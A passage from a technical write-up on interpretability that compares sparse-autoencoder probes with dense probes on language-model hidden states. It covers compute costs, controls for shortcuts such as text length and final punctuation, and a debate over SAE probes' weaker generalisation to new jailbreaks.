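Last-token and mean probes are therefore easy to run on many datasets, while an attention probe needs a thousand times more storage than they do. A probe that reads all 42 layers, like those of Meyoyan and Del Corro, would need about 316 GB for this one dataset. They suggest storing the hidden states before training the probe, so the language model doesn't have to run again for each of the roughly 100 configurations they tried per dataset.

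An SAE probe can use less storage than an attention probe because the latents are sparse and a maximum can be updated one token at a time. But selecting the latents requires running the full SAE encoder on the labelled texts, even if the finished probe keeps only 128 of its rows. This adds about 1.4% to the compute needed to run Gemma on those texts with 16,384 latents, and 90% with a million.

Fitting the probes takes little compute compared with running Gemma. A thousand passes of logistic regression over 1,024 last-token vectors take about 7.3 billion multiply-adds, less than Gemma uses on one token. Training a one-head attention probe for 100 passes over all the tokens takes about as much compute as Gemma uses on 160 tokens, and training the 128-unit network takes at most as much as Gemma uses on 10,400 tokens. The full dataset has over a million tokens, so even extensive tuning adds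 relatively little compute if the hidden states are on disk. Repeatedly reading those 7.5 GB of hidden states is the slow part.

### What it costs to train the SAE

*Gemma Scope* gives enough detail to estimate training compute. Its SAEs with 16,384 latents were trained on 4 billion tokens, those with a million on 16 billion, and the rest on 8 billion. For each token, the encoder and decoder together take 2Wd multiply-adds, and computing the gradients takes about 4Wd more, for a total of about 6Wd. Producing the hidden states takes another 4.2 billion multiply-adds per token if Gemma stops after layer 20.

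| Width | Producing hidden states | Training the SAE | Total | Equivalent number of labelled datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ | 0.14 × 10¹⁹ | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 4,100 |
| 131,072 | 3.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 5.6 × 10¹⁹ | 12,800 |
| 1,048,576 | 6.7 × 10¹⁹ | 36 × 10¹⁹ | 43 × 10¹⁹ | 98,000 |

The last column is the total divided by the compute needed to run Gemma on the 1,024 labelled texts above. These are estimates for one SAE trained in isolation, but the 6Wd rule fits the timing in *Gemma Scope*. *Gemma Scope* gives 45 milliseconds for a batch of 4,096 tokens at width 131,072 on eight TPUv3 chips, with the chips running at about half their maximum throughput. At that speed, 8 billion tokens take about a day.

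For the narrow SAE, 92% of the compute goes into running Gemma rather than training the SAE. Storing the hidden states therefore greatly reduces the compute needed to train more SAEs on the same layer, for example to provide a choice of L0 values. Storing them for 8 billion tokens at one layer of the 9B model takes about 100 TiB of disk space, at four bytes per number. Google DeepMind still found that keeping hidden states for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them, though it adds that generating them during training may be better if disk space is limited or the training settings are known in advance.

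Sharing the SAE between tasks reduces A/n quickly, but A is very large. With 113 datasets, the narrow SAE still takes 37 times as much compute per dataset as extracting the hidden states. With 10,000 tasks, it would take 0.4 times as much. Someone who trains an SAE for a single classifier therefore spends nearly all of their compute on the SAE.

Training the narrow SAE takes as much compute as running Gemma on 2 billion tokens. For a service that processes a trillion tokens, that adds only about 0.2%. Goodfire makes a similar argument, describing SAE probes as a toolkit that a company can train once and apply to many tasks. This reuse saves compute only if the SAE keeps working on those tasks, and a new language model needs a new SAE.

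### Unlabelled text as a hidden advantage

Compute is easier to match than data, especially when the SAE's training text resembles the task.

Bricken and colleagues measured the effect on their own classifiers for biological weapons. Putting the classifier's texts into the same format as the SAE's training text, with markers for the human's and the assistant's turns, improved the SAE probes. Adding synthetic biology text to SAE training improved them further on every test set except the "human" one, probably because the added text resembled that set less than the others. So part of the SAE probes' performance came from unlabelled text close to the test data.

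Other groups chose their unlabelled text differently. Tillman and Mossing trained their SAE on 136 billion tokens of general text and 7.7 billion tokens of conversations, with no task-specific text. Goodfire included Japanese web text, a sensible choice for a product with many Japanese users. Comparing Goodfire's SAE with one trained only on English would show how much of its probes' lead in Japanese came from the Japanese text.

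We can make the comparison fairer by also using the SAE's training text for the dense probe. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which hidden states vary most, and it needs no labels. We can run it on the hidden states from that text, keep the first few hundred components and fit the dense probe on those.

The details matter here, because simply rotating the hidden states into the PCA axes does nothing. An L2 penalty depends only on the length of w, and a rotation leaves that length unchanged. PCA helps only if we drop some components or rescale them. Rescaling every component to the same variance, known as whitening, changes the penalty from λ‖w‖² to

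λ wᵀΣw,

where Σ is the covariance of the hidden states on the unlabelled text. The quantity wᵀΣw is the variance of the probe's score on that text. A whitened probe therefore prefers directions that stay quiet on ordinary text. Suppose two directions separate the labelled classes equally well, but scores along one have a standard deviation of 5 on ordinary text and scores along the other have 0.5. The ordinary L2 penalty treats the two the same, and the whitened one penalises the first 100 times more.

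Whitening also amplifies directions that hardly vary, which may contain only noise, so the number of components needs tuning on validation data. Apart from this tuning, whitening takes little compute. Adding a token to the covariance takes about 13 million multiply-adds, compared with 352 million for a training step of the narrow SAE, and a few million tokens may be enough. In use, the projection and the probe's weights combine into one vector, so the probe still takes 3,584 multiply-adds per token.

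PCA is linear, so it can't give the dense probe everything that an SAE gets from unlabelled text. If an SAE probe beats a whitened dense probe, the remaining gain may come from sparsity or from the non-linear latents. An autoencoder of the same width, trained on the same text without a sparsity constraint, would help to separate the two. Training a second SAE on general text only is another way to match the data. Comparing both SAEs with both dense probes would show how much the domain text helps each representation.

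The test texts should stay out of all this training, even without their labels. An SAE trained on them can learn latents specific to those texts, and a probe would then do better on them than on new texts. Overlap with the language model's training data matters less for this comparison, because it affects the hidden states that both probes use.

### How many tokens an SAE needs

The estimates above assume billions of tokens, which may be far more than a probe requires. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million, using four SAE types on three language models. Its probing test, taken from SAEBench, measures how accurately the single best latent predicts a label.

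The table shows their results for Gemma-2-2B. A latent counts as recovered if it pairs with one in the 500-million-token SAE whose encoder and decoder directions are both close to its own.

| | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gained by using 500 million instead, ReLU | +0.018 | +0.016 | +0.004 |
| Accuracy gained by using 500 million instead, BatchTopK | −0.022 | −0.036 | −0.006 |
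| Latents recovered, ReLU | 28% | 41% | 47% |
| Latents recovered, BatchTopK | 2% | 17% | 29% |

More unlabelled data doesn't reliably make a single latent a better classifier. For ReLU SAEs, the two larger gains are statistically significant but small. For BatchTopK, the SAEs with less data did better on average, though with only four pairs of SAEs the differences could easily be noise. On Qwen3-8B, accuracy sometimes fell as the data grew. One BatchTopK SAE went from 0.738 with 5 million tokens to 0.646 with 500 million.

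The latents changed much more than the accuracy. In one pair that the procedure matched only moderately well, the small SAE's latent activated on medical topics and the large SAE's on mathematical expressions and code. Some of this difference would occur even with equal data, since earlier work found that SAEs trained on the same text from different random seeds learn substantially different latents. A classifier can use whichever latents an SAE learns, but anyone who wants to interpret them, or expects to find them again in another SAE, has reason to use more data.

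If 50 million tokens and a single pass were enough for Gemma-2-9B, the narrow SAE would take only as much compute as extracting hidden states for 52 labelled datasets. A study with 113 datasets would then use less compute on its SAE than on its labelled texts. However, the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues shows only that less data may be enough, not how much compute that saves. They kept 1%, 5% or 10% of the hidden states that the language model produced, so the small budgets still included the compute for producing the rest. The paper also reports keeping the number of optimisation steps fixed while using each retained hidden state only once, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed batch size.

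Single-latent accuracy with ReLU SAEs fell by 0.005 to 0.019 when Ghosh's team gave the SAEs hidden states chosen to be as different from each other as possible, rather than chosen at random. This selection method favours unusually long hidden-state vectors, which may not be the most useful for classification.

Vector length matters in another experiment as well. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, note that an ordinary encoder multiplies its row by the hidden state, so a long hidden state gives every well-aligned latent a larger input. They replaced that product with

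‖x‖^a · cos(x, e_i),

up to a scale and a constant, where x is measured from the decoder's constant. With a = 1 this is the ordinary product, and with a = 0 only the direction counts. They let training choose a. When all latents shared one value, it settled at about 0.26.

On Qwen3-8B, with 500 million tokens and matched reconstruction, single-latent accuracy was 0.667 for the standard SAE and 0.813 for the version in which each latent learned its own *a*. Both had 65,536 latents, and the change increases the parameter count by at most 0.1%. The new version was better on seven of eight datasets, with the largest gains in detecting languages and code, but slightly worse on sentiment.

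That gain of 0.146 is much larger than the typical effect of a hundredfold change in data. An SAE's token count is therefore a poor measure of how useful its latents are for probing. The result also complicates the earlier finding that SAE design hardly affects probes, although the two experiments differ in the designs they cover and the number of latents the probe can use. Naihin and Stambler found that the gain shrank to 0.094 with five latents, and it may shrink further with 128. They compared SAEs with each other, so a better SAE could still lose to an attention probe on hidden states.

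### Three ways to match the costs

No single way of matching costs is right for every reader. Three are defensible, and they answer different questions.

| Rule | Costs that count | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Equal deployment cost | Running the probe | Which probe should a service run, given a fixed budget per token? |
| Equal total cost | Everything, including SAE training | Is it worth training an SAE for this model? |
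| SAE already available | Extraction, fitting and running | Should someone who can download an SAE use it? |

Which dense baselines match an SAE probe's compute at deployment depends on how the SAE probe runs. If it needs only its own 128 encoder rows, the matching baselines are the trained 128-unit network and an attention probe with many heads. If it has to rank a million latents at every token, the dense baseline can use up to 3.8 billion multiply-adds per token. A full pass through Gemma 2 2B takes only about 2.6 billion, so a fair baseline could be a second language model fine-tuned for the task.

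Tillman and Mossing recommend prompted probing if there is compute to spare at run time, and SAE probes if there isn't. They treat the compute for training the SAE as already spent, so a reader who has to train one needs a comparison that includes it.

If total compute is held equal, the dense probe can use as much extra compute as it took to train the SAE. That compute could go toward trying more layers, using a larger language model or creating more training data. For the narrow SAE, it would be enough for Gemma to generate about 1.9 million synthetic texts of 1,024 tokens each. A dense probe trained on even a small part of those texts might beat the SAE probe, but no comparison so far has tested this. The comparison must also report the number of tasks, because training an SAE may be worthwhile for a thousand classifiers even if it is wasteful for one.

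If the SAE is already available, the compute and billions of tokens used to train it are irrelevant. Somebody choosing a classifier can take the probe that does best on validation data, as in the "quiver of arrows" approach. If the SAE probe wins under this rule, that is a good reason to use a downloaded SAE, but it doesn't show whether sparse latents make better use of unlabelled text than PCA would. Testing that requires a comparison with a dense probe that has access to the same text.

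## Checking for shortcuts and interpreting the result

A probe that outperforms others in a fair comparison may still not detect the concept that the label stands for. If the positive and negative texts in a dataset differ in some trivial way, such as their length or last character, the probe can get a high AUC by using that difference instead. Kantamneni and colleagues found examples of this among their own datasets when they looked for the single latent that best classified each one.

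### Full stops and text length

In one dataset, the task is to tell whether a person or ChatGPT wrote a text. The best single latent at the last token had an AUC of 0.82, but it fires mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human texts were more likely to end in a space. For a cue that is either present or absent,

AUC = 0.5 + (p₁ − p₀)/2,

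where p₁ and p₀ are the shares of positive and negative texts that have it. If 80% of the AI texts and 16% of the human texts ended in a full stop, that alone would give an AUC of 0.82.

Cues like this are a particular problem for last-token probes, because the final hidden state contains the identity of the final token. Max-pooled latents are less exposed because nearly every text has a full stop somewhere, so the maximum of a full-stop latent is about the same in both classes. In the pooling experiment, max-pooled latents scored 0.960 on this dataset and last-token latents 0.953, so the texts must contain other evidence too. The dense last-token probe scored 0.975, but it is unclear how much of that comes from the final character. Retraining the probes after stripping spaces and punctuation from the end of every text would answer this.

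Another latent had an AUC of about 0.99 on each of three datasets about news topics. It also scored 1.000 on a dataset that labels whether a text is short, so it apparently tracks length. Topic can't explain the three news results if each dataset uses the other topics as negatives. The latent's activation is a single number, so it can rank one topic above the others and another below them, but a third must fall in between. With four equally common topics, the latent's AUC for that third topic can't exceed 0.67. More likely, the positive and negative texts differ in length because of how the datasets were assembled. The pooling experiment included two of these datasets, and every probe scored 1.000 on both, so they can't help rank the methods.

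A last-token probe can easily pick up the length of a text, because a hidden state contains its token's position and the last token's position is the text's length. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, a linear regression on single hidden states explained 99% of the variance in the logarithm of token position in GPT-2, and 92% to 94% in three Pythia models.

### Controls to run before believing a win

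A classifier given only the length or only the last token would have exposed these shortcuts within seconds. The table lists these two controls and five others.

| Control | How to run it | What a high score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Text length | Logistic regression on the numbers of tokens and characters | Length gives the label away |
| Last token | Logistic regression on which token comes last | The classes end differently |
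| Bag of words | Logistic regression on how often each word occurs | Vocabulary is enough to predict the label |
| Shuffled labels | Shuffle the labels across all texts, then rerun everything | Test data leaked into training or selection |
| Untrained model | Same probe on a language model with random weights | The label needs little of what the model learned |
| Random latents | Same SAE probe on k latents drawn at random | Almost any latents would do |
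| Largest principal component | Logistic regression on the hidden state's position along its direction of greatest variance | The label is linked to the overall size of the hidden states |

A high score on one of the first three controls shows only that the probe could have used the shortcut. To find out whether it did, we can recompute the AUC using only pairs of a positive and a negative text with similar lengths. If the AUC drops from 0.95 to 0.60, most of the original result came from length. We can check the final token the same way, using pairs that end in the same token. Testing on texts without the shortcut is better, if we can collect them.

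The bag-of-words control is more informative for some labels than others. If the label is whether a text contains the phrase "living room", the control should be nearly perfect, because the words define the label. A probe that also scores 0.99 may be useful, but its score isn't evidence that the language model has a concept of living rooms. A high bag-of-words score is more worrying for a label such as whether one sentence implies another, because word counts shouldn't be enough to predict the label.

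The shuffled-label control has to repeat the whole procedure, including latent selection and tuning. Its AUC should average 0.5. With 100 positive and 100 negative test texts, the AUC from a single shuffle has a standard error of 0.041, so a value of 0.56 is only weak evidence of a leak. An average of 0.56 over 20 shuffles would point to a leak. Shuffling doesn't reveal shortcuts such as length, because it breaks their link to the label. It also doesn't reveal texts duplicated across the training and test sets, unless every copy gets the same shuffled label.

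An untrained transformer still passes information about its input tokens through its layers. The last token's hidden state mostly reflects that token and partly the earlier ones, so a last-token probe could still use a final full stop as a shortcut. If a probe scores 0.92 on the trained model and 0.90 on the untrained one, training the language model accounts for only 0.02 of the score. For this control, an SAE probe needs a new SAE trained on the untrained model's hidden states, because the original SAE's latents don't apply to them.

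Both sides of a comparison should have the same controls. A shortcut can also favour one side. For example, text length favours the SAE probe when only that probe sums over tokens.

### Random latents and the largest component

The last two controls in the table come from *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. In many language models, a few dimensions of the hidden state take enormous values at a few tokens, often the first one. In the middle layers of the ten models studied, 70% to 99.9% of the variance lies along one direction, the first principal component. In Pythia-1.4B, a hidden state's position along this direction correlates almost perfectly with the vector's length.

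The study trained probes on eight of the models, using film reviews (SST-2), news topics (AG News), Amazon reviews and short messages labelled by emotion. After removing duplicates, it used up to 2,000 training and 500 test texts per class for each task. For the SAE probes, it selected latents by mutual information within each cross-validation fold. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four tasks, where random guessing would average about 35%.

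| Input to the probe | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest principal component, mean | 38.2 | 38.4 | 39.8 |
| 20 random latents, mean | 47.8 | 45.5 | 47.1 |
| 1 selected latent, mean | 59.1 | 58.2 | 62.7 |
| 20 selected latents, last token | 63.5 | 71.2 | 69.1 |
| 20 selected latents, mean | 75.1 | 79.4 | 79.8 |
| 100 selected latents, mean | 79.0 | 83.3 | 83.9 |
| Hidden states, mean | 80.0 | 86.4 | 86.4 |

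The largest component is almost useless on its own, and removing it from the hidden states changes the dense probe's accuracy by less than 0.2 points. Twenty random latents do better than guessing, but selected ones are 26 to 34 points more accurate across the eight models. The SAE probes therefore pass both controls. They are still less accurate than the dense probe in every model, by 1 to 4 points with 100 latents and 5 to 7 points with 20.

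Averaging 20 latents over the tokens beat reading them at the last token by 8 to 18 points. In Kantamneni's experiment, last-token latents did better than mean-pooled ones on average. The four tasks here favour pooling, which probably explains much of the conflict. The two methods also used different parts of the text, since the mean covered at most the first 64 tokens, while the last token came from texts of up to 128 tokens. All the dense probes in the study use the mean, so we can't tell whether hidden states would lose as much at the last token.

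The SAEs were also small, only four times as wide as the hidden state, and were trained on just 5 million tokens from Wikipedia. A better SAE might narrow the gap to the dense probe. Training the SAE with the largest component removed did not narrow it, and changed average accuracy by less than one point in every model, so massive activations seem to do little harm to SAE probes on these tasks.

They can cause a different problem for mean pooling, because they can make the mean depend on a text's length. Suppose the first token has a value of 1,000 along the largest component and every other token has 0. The mean is 20 for a text of 50 tokens and 10 for a text of 100, so a probe can use it to predict length. Leaving the first token out of the average removes this cue in some models. In Llama-3.1-8B, it cuts the component's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share stays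 at 99.7%, so the largest component still needs checking after the first token is left out.

### What latents add when accuracy is equal

If a dense probe and an SAE probe score the same and both pass the controls, the main remaining argument for SAE latents is that people can interpret them and so notice problems that the score doesn't show.

Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE latent to find labelling errors in CoLA, an established set of English sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. The latent, from their widest SAE, had an AUC of 0.76 and seemed to fire on ungrammatical text. It also fired on some sentences labelled grammatical, and many of those labels turned out to be wrong, such as the one for "An example of these substances be tobacco."

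Logistic regression on hidden states also exposed mislabeled sentences. Most of the sentences labeled grammatical that it classified as ungrammatical with high confidence were in fact ungrammatical. The tobacco sentence was near the top of both lists.

To estimate how many labels were wrong, Kantamneni and colleagues had three large language models judge 1,000 sentences. The majority vote differed from the original label on 25% of them. They then trained a dense probe, an SAE probe with 128 latents and a classifier on the single latent, all on the original labels. All three matched the vote about as often as the original labels did. On the sentences where the vote and the label differed, the single latent was the most accurate, followed by the 128 latents, and the dense probe was much less accurate.

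If the latent is more accurate than the dense probe on mislabelled sentences but their overall accuracies are equal, the latent must be less accurate on correctly labelled ones. For example, if a quarter of the sentences are mislabelled, a dense probe that is right on 90% of the correctly labelled sentences and 30% of the mislabelled ones is right 75% of the time overall. So is a latent that is right on 80% and 60%. The latent matches the labels less often, which improves its accuracy only where the labels are wrong. This makes it good for finding suspicious labels, but not more accurate on grammar overall.

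The vote isn't fully reliable either. In an earlier check, native English speakers disagreed with only 13% of the labels. A latent from one language model may also respond to the same oddities that other language models flag, which would raise its score against their vote. Asking people to judge the disputed sentences without seeing the labels would show how much of the latent's advantage is real.

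Smith and colleagues also used latents to check their data on harmful requests. Only the harmless set contained questions, and one of the latents that best separated the two classes seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers removed this and other formatting differences before the main experiment, so the dense probe benefited from the SAE too. They aren't sure they would have noticed the problem with dense probes alone unless they had read the texts. They point out that the SAE doesn't have to be one trained on the model being probed, since the aim is to inspect the data. A public SAE for a small model can help check a dataset for a probe on a larger model.

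We can do a similar check with a dense probe. Kantamneni and colleagues ran their probe for AI-written text over 2.8 million tokens of general text and listed the tokens with the highest average scores. Most were punctuation marks, which pointed to the same shortcut as the latent. (The marker that opens each text scored highest, probably because of its massive activations, so it makes sense to skip the first token.) Kantamneni and colleagues argue that latents are still better when a dataset has several shortcuts, because each can show up as a separate latent, whereas a dense probe combines them into one direction. With a dense probe, we can remove the first shortcut we find from the texts, retrain the probe and check again, but this takes longer.

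### When the descriptions are wrong

Latents are also convenient to inspect because sites such as Neuronpedia already have descriptions of many of them. A language model writes each description from examples of text that activates the latent. The table shows some latents whose descriptions don't match what they turned out to classify.

| Description, shortened | What the latent classified | AUC |
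|---|---|---|
| Statistical or numerical data | AI or human text, through punctuation | 0.82 |
| Mathematical or programming notation | Short or long text | 1.00 |
| Names of researchers and scientific authors | Whether a place is in Italy | 0.99 |
| Events, activities or items in particular settings | Clickbait headlines | 0.97 |

Both shortcut latents are in this table. Someone who read only their descriptions would have suspected a problem, because numerical data has little to do with whether an AI wrote a text. But they would have looked for the wrong cause. A second language model described the clickbait latent as responding to travel and tourist attractions.

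*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* measured how well such descriptions work. One language model wrote a description, and another used it to predict whether the latent fired on new excerpts. For randomly chosen latents, the predictions had an average AUC between 0.70 and 0.83, depending on the model and the source of the description. When the non-firing excerpts came from texts where a similar latent fired, the AUC dropped to between 0.64 and 0.71. A description is therefore a reasonable first guess about a latent, but it is often too vague to distinguish it from similar latents.

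A common way to choose which latents to interpret is to rank them by how much the language model's predictions get worse when each one is set to zero. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the top 50 latents in this ranking had no close match in a second SAE trained from a different random seed, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. Many of the top latents jointly reconstruct the largest principal component, and each SAE divides that component among its latents differently. To explain a probe, it is safer to rank latents by how much they change the probe's own score.

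After choosing a latent, we can read the texts that activate it and then edit one. If adding a full stop to a human text sharply raises the "AI" score, the probe relies on punctuation, even if the latent's description doesn't mention it. This test works equally well on a dense probe. So if the probes are equally accurate, latents mainly save time in finding what to test. That may be very useful to someone who already has an SAE, but it is a weak reason to train one.

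### What a loss shows about SAEs

In the harmful-intent experiment, a dense probe handled new jailbreaks better than SAE probes did, which started an argument about what it means when SAE probes do worse. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote both that study and Kantamneni's, gave his view in an exchange that Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, reposted under DeepMind's write-up.

Nanda starts from the early hope that SAEs would break activations down completely into crisp, interpretable concepts. If they did, he thinks SAE probes should have done better. He would have been satisfied with a narrow loss, but he takes the large gap as a sign that the SAE failed to find the right concepts. Either harmful intent isn't a real concept in the model, or the SAE is bad at finding it. This experiment was only one of several reasons he became more pessimistic about SAEs. Attempts to use them on other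 tasks had also failed, and researchers had found flaws such as absorption and missing concepts.

Marks disagrees that the experiment tests this. He thinks it tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. He expects that even if an SAE had perfect latents with nothing missing, sparse probes on them might not generalise much better than dense probes.

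An SAE probe could learn a shortcut even if every latent were perfect. Suppose an SAE has latents that perfectly detect weapons, violence, fraud and question marks. The harmful training requests are split equally among weapons, violence and fraud, and none is a question. Half of the harmless requests are questions. If all latents fire with strength 1, the difference in class means is 0.33 for each of the three harm latents and 0.50 for the question-mark latent, so a probe with k = 1 selects the question-mark latent. A probe with k = 4 uses all four, but training will usually still give the question-mark latent some weight because it helps classify the training texts.

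Marks would accept a different experiment as a fair test, in which people use their understanding of the latents to choose which ones the probe may use. In the example, they would remove the question-mark latent. Pruning latents by o1's relevance ranking was a small version of this and helped little, but o1 had only the latents' descriptions, some of which may have been wrong.

Another commenter in the same discussion notes that a model's concept of harmful intent may match the benchmark's definition in most cases but not all. A perfect SAE would find the model's concept, so a probe on that SAE would make mistakes by the benchmark's definition. The commenter suggests predicting the model's behavior instead, such as whether it will refuse a request, because finding the model's own concept should help with that task.

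The researchers who reported negative results accept part of this criticism. Smith and colleagues write that they became less sure whether even an optimal SAE should beat a dense probe under distribution shift. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that the model's true features might help a probe only slightly. Marks has the better argument about what the experiment proves, because an SAE probe can do worse due to the SAE itself, the use of only a few latents, or a label that doesn't match the model's concepts. Nanda's practical point still holds, though. People care about detecting harmful requests, and anyone who needs a detector should use the dense probe, whatever the reason for the gap.

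### A test with known features

The dispute is hard to settle on real models because nobody knows their true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) therefore generated artificial activations for *SynthSAEBench*. Each activation is a 768-dimensional vector that sums the directions of its active features, on average 34 out of 16,384. Some features tend to occur together, and many can fire only when a more general feature does, as "dog" implies "animal". Every feature is a single direction, which is the situation SAEs are designed for.

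Of the five types of SAE trained, each with 4,096 latents, a Matryoshka SAE did best, with a mean F1 of about 0.88. Logistic regression on the activations reached 0.974. The two scores measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't directly show how much worse an SAE probe is.

| | SAE, F1 of about 0.88 | Logistic regression, F1 of 0.974 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | One latent | All 768 dimensions |
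| Labels | None | Whether the feature fired, for 1.6 million samples |
| Cut-off | Any value above zero counts as firing | Tuned for each feature to maximise F1 |
| What it has to detect | The feature closest in direction to the latent | Each of the 4,096 most frequent features |
| Average taken over | Latents | Features |

The 0.88 measures how well a latent detects its closest feature without using labels. Nobody trained a classifier on the latents, so it is not the score of an SAE probe as defined here. It also leaves out every feature that isn't the closest match of some latent. With only 4,096 latents, that is at least 12,288 of the 16,384 features.

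The choice of features matters because F1 depends on how often a feature fires. A detector that catches 95% of a feature's occurrences and raises a false alarm on 0.2% of the other samples has an F1 of 0.97 if the feature fires on 10% of samples, but 0.88 if it fires on 1%, because false alarms are then a larger share of all alarms. The logistic regressions only had to detect the most frequent features. The latents may mostly match frequent features too, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not compare the two methods on the same set of features.

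The SAE's score also depends on the cut-off. Raising the L0 of the SAEs increased recall and reduced precision, so their latents could fire too often or too rarely depending on the L0. Tuning the cut-off with labels would probably improve the score. To measure the loss due to the SAE itself, we would need logistic regressions on its latents, with the same features, labels and tuned cut-offs as the regressions on the activations.

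Even so, the benchmark gives some support to Nanda's suspicion about SAEs. None of the five types recovered the features perfectly, although every feature was a single direction. This makes poor SAE training a plausible explanation for losses on real models, but doesn't confirm it, because the artificial data may differ from real activations in ways that matter. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say they don't know how many features a real model has or how strongly they are correlated. They also deliberately gave the SAEs fewer latents than there were true features, which encourages each latent to mix several features. They consider this realistic because an SAE for a real model probably also has fewer latents than the model has features.

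The same results also fit Marks's argument. With this many labels, and with test data from the same source as the training data, the logistic regressions had a mean AUC of 0.9999. Even perfect latents could have raised AUC by only 0.0001 and F1 by 0.026. The benchmark doesn't test few labels or distribution shift, where people hoped latents would help.

It could be extended to do so by making one feature a shortcut that correlates with the label in training but not in the test, and making the label depend on several other features, as harmful intent might. We could then train three probes on the same few hundred labels: a sparse probe on the true features, a sparse probe on SAE latents and a dense probe on the activations. If the sparse probe on the true features also lost to the dense probe, Marks would be right that losing to a dense probe is weak evidence about the quality of the latents.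 If it beat the dense probe but the probe on SAE latents lost, the problem would be the SAE.
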